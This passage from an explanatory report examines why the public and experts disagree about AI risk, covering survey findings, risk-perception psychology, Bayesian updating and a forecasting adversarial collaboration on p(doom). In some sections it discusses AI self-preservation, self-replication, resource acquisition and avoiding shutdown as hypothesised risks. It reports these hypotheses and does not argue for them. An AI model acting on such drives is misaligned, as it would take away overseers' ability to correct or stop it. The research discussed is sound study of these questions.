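Unfamiliarity with AI explains less of the difference. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. If novelty were the main source of the worry, the worry should have eased as AI became ordinary. Novelty could still be the main source, though, if AI changes so fast that it never stops being new.

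### One feeling for both risk and benefit

The riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they usually think it is, even though we might expect the risky technologies in use to be fairly useful, because people tend to abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. Ali Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that the link between the two judgements depends on how good or bad people feel about the technology. The idea that people base both judgements on an overall feeling became known as the affect heuristic.

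A correlation cannot show that the feeling comes first, so Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson ran two experiments, described in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one, some students rated technologies under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. Their ratings of risk and benefit were more negatively correlated than those of students without time pressure. In the other, students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described only the risk or only the benefit, as either high or low. Students who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risk, and those who read that its risk was high tended to lower their estimate of its benefits.

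Time pressure strengthened the pattern in the first experiment, which counts against explaining the second result without feelings. On that explanation, a student who learns that nuclear power is very useful might infer that engineers have had good reason to make it safe. But this inference takes thought, so time pressure should have weakened the pattern.

The German survey shows the same pattern for AI. The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.52 across the 71 statements and −0.64 across the 1,100 people, where −1 would be a perfect opposition and 0 no relation. Brauner and colleagues also estimated how the two ratings combine into the overall one. Leaving out a small interaction that was not statistically significant, their equation is

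overall ≈ 0.01 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit

with each rating on a scale from −1 to +1. If people find one use of AI ten points riskier than another on the 100-point scale, and equally useful, they will rate it about five points less positively. Ten extra points of usefulness are worth about seven. (The abstract gives slightly different weights, −0.50 and +0.71.) Risk and benefit together account for about 96% of the variation in the overall ratings, while the perceived likelihood of a statement had no significant relation to how positively people rated it.

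The 96% is less impressive than it looks because it describes averages over about 230 people per statement, in which most individual differences cancel out. Also, calling something positive is already close to saying that its usefulness outweighs its risk.

Brauner and colleagues call the opposition between risk and benefit a "cognitive bias", but their data do not establish this. Some of the statements, such as the one about criminals, describe things that are both dangerous and useless to most people. The correlation across people is better evidence, but it could also come from a reasonable belief that AI is unreliable, since anyone who believes this should expect AI to be both more harmful and less useful. To show that a feeling causes the correlation, researchers would have to test whether good news about AI's benefits, with no information about its risks, makes people less afraid of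 it. Finucane and colleagues ran this kind of test for nuclear power.

There is also evidence that people do not judge everything about AI by one feeling. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They used separate sets of questions to measure how people perceived AI's benefits and risks to society, then asked how appropriate people found six military uses, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more support for these uses. Each extra point of perceived risk also went with 0.10 points more support, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

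Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own army to have it because others will. A high risk rating may also only mean that someone thinks AI is important, or some people may choose high numbers whatever the question. The result comes from comparing people who see equal benefits in AI, so a general good or bad feeling could still influence the answers about benefits. Still, the result shows that people who think AI is risky do not automatically oppose its uses.

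One group can also be both more hopeful and more fearful about AI than another. YouGov (2026) found in May that young American adults were more likely than older ones to believe that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, and also to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. Different young people may have given these two answers, but if the same people gave both, a single feeling about AI cannot explain them.

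### Risks that fit a way of life

The affect heuristic doesn't explain why people have different feelings. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people pick out the dangers that support their view of how society should be run. Someone who resents big business will readily believe that factories are poisoning the rivers, because that would be a reason to restrict business, while someone who admires free markets will be slower to believe it.

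Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed this into a testable theory called cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to fit their beliefs about facts to the values of their group. In a 2009 experiment, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which few of them knew much about. Among those given no further information, people with different values gave similar answers. Among those who first read a balanced account of the possible risks and benefits, people who favoured individualism and hierarchy became more positive, while people who favoured equality and community became more negative.

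On this account, people's values affect how likely they think a factual claim is to be true, as well as how they weigh the same facts. This is a distortion, because a dislike of inequality is not evidence about what tiny particles do to the lungs.

The evidence that lasting values determine people's views of AI is mixed. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, and by 2026 Democrats were more worried. The parties did not swap their views on equality and authority in those five years, so their positions on AI should not have reversed if lasting values determined them.

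People may instead be reacting to who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, and the current administration is Republican. Kahan could answer that people's values stayed the same while AI came to stand for something else, such as the power of a few rich companies. This may be true, but it would be more convincing if someone had predicted the reversal.

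Jungherr and colleagues measured two values more directly than party does. Support for military AI was 0.17 points higher for each point of hawkishness, or readiness to use military force, which is well under half the difference for each point of perceived benefits. A moral objection to machines that make life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to overall support for the six uses, but it was clearly associated with opposition to the system that kills without human intervention, the least popular use in every country. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so knowing a person's nationality helps little in predicting their view of military AI.

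### What people stand to lose

Differences in exposure could explain why young Americans have changed their minds. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over, according to McClain and Park. By 2026 the share among under-30s had risen to 55%. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 62% to 75% among young Americans in one year. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in the most exposed jobs gives them grounds for this expectation.

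Exposure to job losses cannot explain why the oldest Americans are the most concerned about AI. Those aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses, at 63%, and few of them still have careers. Yet 59% of them are more concerned than excited, the highest share of any age group. Older Germans in Brauner's survey also saw more risk in AI than younger ones did. But age, gender and two measures of how ready people felt for new technology together accounted for only 6% of the differences in perceived risk.

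In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described by Konduparty (2026), 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Education largely determines what work people do, yet the fear was similar across levels of education, which suggests that people don't worry in proportion to their jobs' exposure to AI. The fear differed more by party, at 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Democrats may work more often in the office jobs that AI can do, or people's politics may affect how they see their own household's prospects.

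There is less evidence on income, and it is mixed. AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll* reports more concern among poorer Americans, with about 41% of those in households on less than $50,000 a year worried that AI will replace them at work. But Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* shows that people in richer countries are more pessimistic than people in poorer ones. Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026) reports the same contrast in views about jobs, based on a Pew survey of 37 countries. This may be because rich countries have more office work for AI to replace, or because people in fast-growing economies are used to technology that makes them better off. South Korea does not fit either explanation well. It is rich and full of technology, but only 16% of its people were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, compared with half of Americans, according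 to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

### Mistakes, or concerns that a death count leaves out?

Researchers who accept most of these findings still disagree about what they imply. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that when the public's fears depart from expert estimates, the public is usually mistaken. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it. When an outcome is frightening enough, they also tend to ignore how unlikely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect.

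Sunstein's evidence includes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. So people took the probability into account when money was at stake, but hardly at all when they faced a shock. Sunstein thinks this matters because money that a government spends on a frightening but tiny risk cannot be spent on a dull one that kills more people. He therefore wants technical experts and cost-benefit analysis to play a large part in regulation.

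Slovic had already given the opposing view in *Perception of Risk* (1987), arguing that experts mostly judge risk by expected deaths, while the public's richer idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. For example, villagers endangered by a chemical plant can rightly complain that they never consented and that owners who live far away get the profits, even if the expected number of deaths is small. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues warned that if we treat public fears as errors, experts will end up settling disputes about values in which everyone should have a say. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural values often work through the same mental shortcuts, and that people can be wrong about the facts whatever their values are. He also accepts that some deaths may reasonably count for more than others,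 but he wants people to give reasons for weighing them differently.

Slovic's own research supports both sides. The League members feared nuclear power even though they thought it killed few people in a normal year, so their fear did not come from overcounting deaths. But the students who changed their view of its risk after reading only about its benefits seem mistaken, and it is hard to see what legitimate concern they were expressing.

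Sunstein's argument is harder to apply to AI than to pesticides because AI experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, which leaves no agreed estimate to compare with the public's. On more ordinary questions, experts and the public may not differ much. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared academic AI experts with the German public on 71 scenarios and found statistically significant but generally small differences.

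People can also mistakenly fear AI too little. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans and found that most knew about failures they could see for themselves, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of problems that start with developers, such as how companies collect data. Learning about these would probably make people more worried. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. In Germany, by contrast, people who felt better prepared for AI saw less risk, although people can feel prepared without being well informed.

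Researchers can tell mistakes from values by asking people to estimate a technology's harm separately from judging whether it is acceptable, as Slovic and colleagues did for nuclear power. Some people may oppose driverless taxis because they think the cars injure more people than human drivers do. They are wrong about Waymo's cars on city streets. Others may know the injury figures and still object that pedestrians never agreed to take part in a company's experiment, an objection that doesn't rest on a mistake about injuries.

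Researchers could next give the correct figure to a random half of the participants. If opposition in that half fell to the level found among people who already knew the figure, the rest had mostly been mistaken. If it stayed the same, values would be one explanation, but participants may also have distrusted the figure, so the researchers would need to ask whether they believed it.

Researchers could also keep the expected number of injuries fixed and vary who suffers them, or whether those people agreed to the risk. If participants' verdicts changed, that would show that they care about fairness or consent. Asking them the same questions about a technology they like would also help. Someone who demands consent from AI companies but not from car makers may just be looking for a reason to dislike AI.

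People may also differ about AI because of fears that have nothing to do with it. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) had people read a newspaper-style report of a tragic death, the readers gave higher estimates of how many people die from other causes, including causes unrelated to the story. Diego-Rosell told Gault that something like this may explain Gallup's results, because people who already have a lot of worry and stress may react more negatively to AI. An experiment could test this by making people anxious about an unrelated subject and then asking for their p(doom). If it rose, even Slovic would have to call the rise a distortion.

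Some people might dread AI even after all of these tests. Sunstein and Slovic could still disagree about whether a government should spend money to relieve that dread when the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere.

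## Why do experts with the same evidence give different probabilities of catastrophe?

Better information might settle some of the public's disagreements about AI, but it has not settled those among people who study the subject. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had 22 experts and skilled forecasters spend eight weeks debating AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, by the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in one half of the group and 0.12% in the other. These probabilities are subjective in that they are credences, which can differ this much even when nobody has reasoned badly.

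### How shared evidence can widen a gap

Bayes' rule describes how a person should change a credence when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose researchers discover something that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 2.5, or a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, about 71%. Someone who starts at 0.12% has odds of about 0.0012, which become 0.012, or a probability of about 1.2%. Both agreed on the strength of the evidence and followed the rule, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

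| | Starts at 20% | Starts at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| After one alarming discovery | 71% | 1.2% |
| After three independent ones | 99.6% | 55% |
| After one equally strong reassuring discovery instead | 2.4% | 0.012% |

With enough evidence, two experts who started with different probabilities would end up close together. People can come to agree about crash rates this way because every million miles of driving adds evidence. Nobody can collect evidence about extinction like that, so the experts' starting probabilities still matter.

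People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio, so the same evidence can move their probabilities in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how their p(doom) would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise it, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.

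### Where the starting probabilities come from

As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, each p(doom) reflects one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to align and how well governments will respond.

Experts' probabilities depend heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases they use to set a starting probability. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species. Both observations are correct, and no further fact about past extinctions or past technologies determines which is the better comparison for AI. A sceptic can point out that people can choose what kind of AI to build, whereas mammoths did not create the humans who hunted them. A concerned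 participant can answer that no earlier technology could make its own plans.

Uncertainty about the reference class makes a very low figure hard to defend. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the mammals are the right comparison, and would put p(doom) at 20% if they were. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 20% = 1% to the sceptic's p(doom), about eight times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. To stay at 0.12%, the sceptic has to be more than 99% sure that the comparison is wrong.

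Long arguments can also turn moderate disagreements into large ones. Many sceptics said that extinction would require a series of things to go wrong, each of them uncertain. If there are five steps and someone gives each a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the overall probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 30% per step it is 0.24%, about seventy times lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom) into four component probabilities, but has to fill them in with rough guesses chosen to match what well-known experts have said. The split can help two people find the step they disagree about, but it doesn't show who is right.

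The concerned participants argued that survival also requires many things to go right. One participant, given the alias Yael, listed "Extinction looks conjunctive" (meaning that several things must all happen) among the best arguments for low risk and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" among the best for high risk. Either outcome tends to look unlikely when broken into steps, so someone who uses this method should try it on both.

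The two groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that people who predict ruin from AI offer "vertically stacked arguments" when they should publish peer-reviewed models, and *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* makes the same complaint about the 2023 study. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but confident predictions of safety also rest on an argument, even if a shorter one, because nobody can yet observe what will have happened by 2100.

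Some experts may differ because they are answering different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have stars. If people are asked how confident they are of rolling a star, they could reasonably say 1/6, because they know of only one star. If they are asked whether a star could come up, they might say 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. Two experts who know the same things about AI could give figures that far apart if one reports how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe and the other reports how far it leaves one possible.

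### Why it isn't enough to know the other person's number

An expert who learns that an equally able colleague has a much higher p(doom) has gained a kind of evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two such people will end up with the same credence. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, they must be perfectly rational users of Bayes' rule and have identical priors, the credences they would hold before seeing any evidence. Their current credences and their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

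Under these conditions, one expert can give a higher probability than another only because of evidence the other lacks. The expert with the lower number should therefore move towards the higher one, even without knowing what that evidence is. The expert with the higher number should also take the lower one into account, and the two cannot settle on different answers.

Real experts don't fully meet any of the conditions of Aumann's theorem. Their priors differ, as the examples of the mammals and the slowly changing world show. They can't be sure that colleagues report their credences honestly, and they doubt each other's judgement. In the 2023 study, seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question said they would not change their p(doom) at all if leading alignment researchers halved theirs. One of the sceptics, Gus, explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to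 me". The theorem does not show that Gus is irrational, because it applies only to people who start with the same priors and trust each other's reasoning.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) described it in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the institute picked people who disagreed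 strongly, the gap between the groups does not measure how far apart experts are in general.

Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants read, wrote out their reasoning and debated online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

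The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. That change happened outside the study, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other or had misunderstood each other's arguments. This looks unlikely, since each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

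The groups expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explains little of their disagreement, because most of it would remain even after they learned what happened by then.

There was stronger evidence that the two groups had different expectations about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

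The institute also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. On this question the groups were much closer:

| Median chance of such a disaster from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
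| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) The longer period explains only part of this agreement. Before 2100, the concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe, but less than five times for the wider set of disasters. So the groups disagree most about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and much less about whether it will do terrible harm at some point. Several sceptics objected to the label because they thought even a 1% risk was high. But the agreement may not mean much, since most research on forecasting accuracy concerns questions resolved within two years.

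The last explanation was that the groups have different worldviews that extend beyond AI. Their different reference classes and levels of trust in theory both support this. It is also the hardest explanation to test, because researchers can attribute almost any disagreement that remains after a debate to worldviews. The institute wants to find out whether the same people would split in the same way over another subject.

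Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Most of those projects could at least run an experiment on the disputed question, but the AI forecasters could not.

### How much would an answer be worth?

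The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the main issue. They and the researchers proposed about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes", usually by 2030, and what their p(doom) would be in that case. The researchers could then work out the p(doom) for a "no", because the two p(doom) figures, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the person's present p(doom).

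A question can sound important but have no value as a crux, because its answer would not change a person's p(doom). In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data notes, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyber breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Eve's p(doom) was 3% whether or not this happened. Questions about faster American economic growth and compulsory government testing of AI also had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group.

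The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with Yael and a sceptic called Blake:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
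| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| p(doom) if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| p(doom) if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

To get one chance for the pair, the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which is a probability of about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

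0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is one point less than the gap today. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.

If the testers found these abilities, Blake and Yael would both worry more and the gap between them would widen, as it does after the alarming discovery in the Bayes example. The gap would narrow only if the testers found nothing, and then almost entirely because Yael would worry less.

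Learning whether an event happened could close a much larger gap between two people who disagreed only about how likely it was. In an invented example from the same study, Alice and Bob both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so their p(doom)s are 1% and 40%. By 2030 they will know whether the growth happened and will agree almost completely. Blake and Yael also disagree about how likely their event is, but they disagree mainly about what it would mean, so Yael's p(doom) would be about a hundred times Blake's whatever the testers found.

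Sceptics' low starting probabilities also limit how much they can expect any crux to change their minds. Someone whose p(doom) is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. The study may have missed better questions. It also does not show how participants would react to several surprises at once, because they considered each question separately. Seventy years would also remain after 2030 for things to go well or badly.

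For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. This could be sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has turned up. It could also be a distortion, if people adjust their beliefs to fit in. The researchers think the first explanation is more likely, but they cannot distinguish between the two with their data.

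### Do the sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Experts can also disagree because they have read different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People with the "tool" view thought future AIs would have no goals of their own, we could always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People with the "agent" view thought advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

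Many of the experts did not know basic ideas from AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. Those who knew the field better were more worried. For instance, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

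Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it. But worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, or a third factor, such as having friends who work in AI safety, could cause both the worry and the familiarity. The link is weak in any case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People can also know the idea without knowing the term, and 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

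Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

Field also tested whether reading changes minds. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews. It could equally be because only 87 people got past the reading,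 about 22 for each text, and each spent less than five minutes on it.

A public event at Harvard had a clearer effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. At the event, Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, then Kestin questioned Soares and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

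| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

We would expect this pattern from Bayes' rule, because experts have already taken into account arguments that newcomers are hearing for the first time. The pattern would also appear if newcomers were simply easier to sway, in which case an equally good speaker on the other side might have lowered their figures. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning which speaker newcomers hear first. They would also need to ask again months later, because the Harvard audience answered immediately afterwards and may have felt some pressure to agree.

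Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same probabilities as people who did not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowing the arguments makes people worry, because nearly everyone there had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he co-wrote both the book and the study and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction.

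Arguments can change the minds of people who hold much firmer beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which an AI offered people evidence suited to their reasons for believing conspiracy theories, and durably reduced their belief. But conspiracy theories often make claims about the past that existing facts can refute. The sceptics and the concerned participants already knew most of each other's facts, and they disagreed about the next 75 years, for which there is no record yet.

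### Who becomes an expert, and who pays them

People choose their careers partly because of what they believe. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to become a safety researcher and a reason not to help build it faster, while few people who think the danger is imaginary are likely to spend a career studying it. So we should expect safety researchers to be more worried than engineers even if neither job changes anyone's mind. Field's survey asked respondents whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6 and people in industry averaged 3.6.

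The choice of superforecasters may also tilt the results. They earned the title on questions that were open for about seven months on average, and over so short a time a prediction that little will change is often right. The habit of predicting little change may make them less accurate on a question about 2100. They could reply that concerned experts have no comparable forecasting record.

Money can distort probability estimates on both sides. AI companies and their staff have a financial stake in the answer, but so does an institute that warns of extinction, which may lose its donors if the danger turns out to be small. These interests do not cancel out exactly, and nobody has measured how strongly each affects people's estimates of p(doom).

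Bayes' rule shows how much to discount an opinion from someone with a stake in the matter. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio of the investor's statement is about one, and it should change nobody's mind. The same applies to a warning from someone whose salary depends on giving warnings. Opinions that go against a person's interest count for more. The sceptics in the 2023 study kept their low figures while taking money from a foundation that also supports AI safety research. As with Hubinger's warning, the discount applies only to a person's say-so, not to their arguments.

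Researchers could learn more by following people over time. If students who go into AI safety are already much more worried than their classmates, selection explains much of the difference between the professions. If the difference appears only after they start work, what they learn there, or who pays them, must matter more.

### New evidence in 2026

Experts and superforecasters now give similar answers about when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree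 before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Both groups had also come to expect more from AI since the summer of 2025. They rated how much it would change society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap narrowed because the superforecasters raised their forecast more, after events that both groups could observe.

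Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), almost none of the people it tracks moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People who follow Bayes' rule should not be able to predict which way their forecast will move next, because if they could, they should change it now. A run of changes in one direction can mean that forecasters were slow to react, or that the news kept surprising them.

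Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive also depend on which reference class the forecaster chooses. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Other fields should soon follow if mathematics is typical of intellectual work. But if AI advanced so quickly in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one may take much longer.

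An earlier date for powerful AI should raise some sceptics' p(doom) more than others'. James, a sceptic in the 2023 study, said the risk would look substantially different over the next few centuries because dangerous AI would take a long time to arrive. Faster progress in mathematics now gives James a reason to reconsider, but it does little to address the doubts of other sceptics, who doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone or could reach people in remote places.

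## Do optimists and pessimists disagree about facts or about values?

The sceptics and the concerned participants argued about how likely a catastrophe is. People may also be optimistic or pessimistic about AI because they want different things. Their dispute would then be subjective, in the sense that it depends on values, and more evidence would not bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues sorted podcast guests' premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations to find out which of these divides the two sides. In the revised version, optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about forecasts and causal claims, and much less about evaluations.

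### Tracing a disagreement to its root

The study covers the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable. Fridman usually talks to guests for two or three hours, which gives them time to explain their reasons for what they believe.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, usually four to seven for each. DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their results with the source and made the final decision. Guests often skip a premise that their argument needs, so the models filled these gaps by assuming that the guest intended a coherent argument. They filled at least one gap for 76% of the conclusions.

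The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one. On extinction, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions make 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 excluding those in which both conclusions came from the same person. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions and, if not, searched for premises that contradicted each other.

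Some of these clashes depend on others. Suppose one person thinks a new road will relieve traffic and calls it money well spent, while another thinks it will attract more cars and calls it a waste. They would probably agree about the money if they agreed about the traffic, so the causal claim about traffic is the *root* disagreement. The models sorted every clash by whether it would disappear if the two people settled another one.

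### Mostly about what AI will do

Guests make some kinds of claim more often than others, so Koçak and colleagues compare the count of each kind of clash with a base rate, the share of all the premises in the two arguments that are of that kind. If two arguments contain ten premises between them and four state current facts, the base rate for facts is 40%. If clashes fell on premises at random, about 40% of them would be over facts.

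Each cell in this table shows the base rate, then the share of root disagreements, both averaged over pairs.

| Kind of claim | Extinction | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
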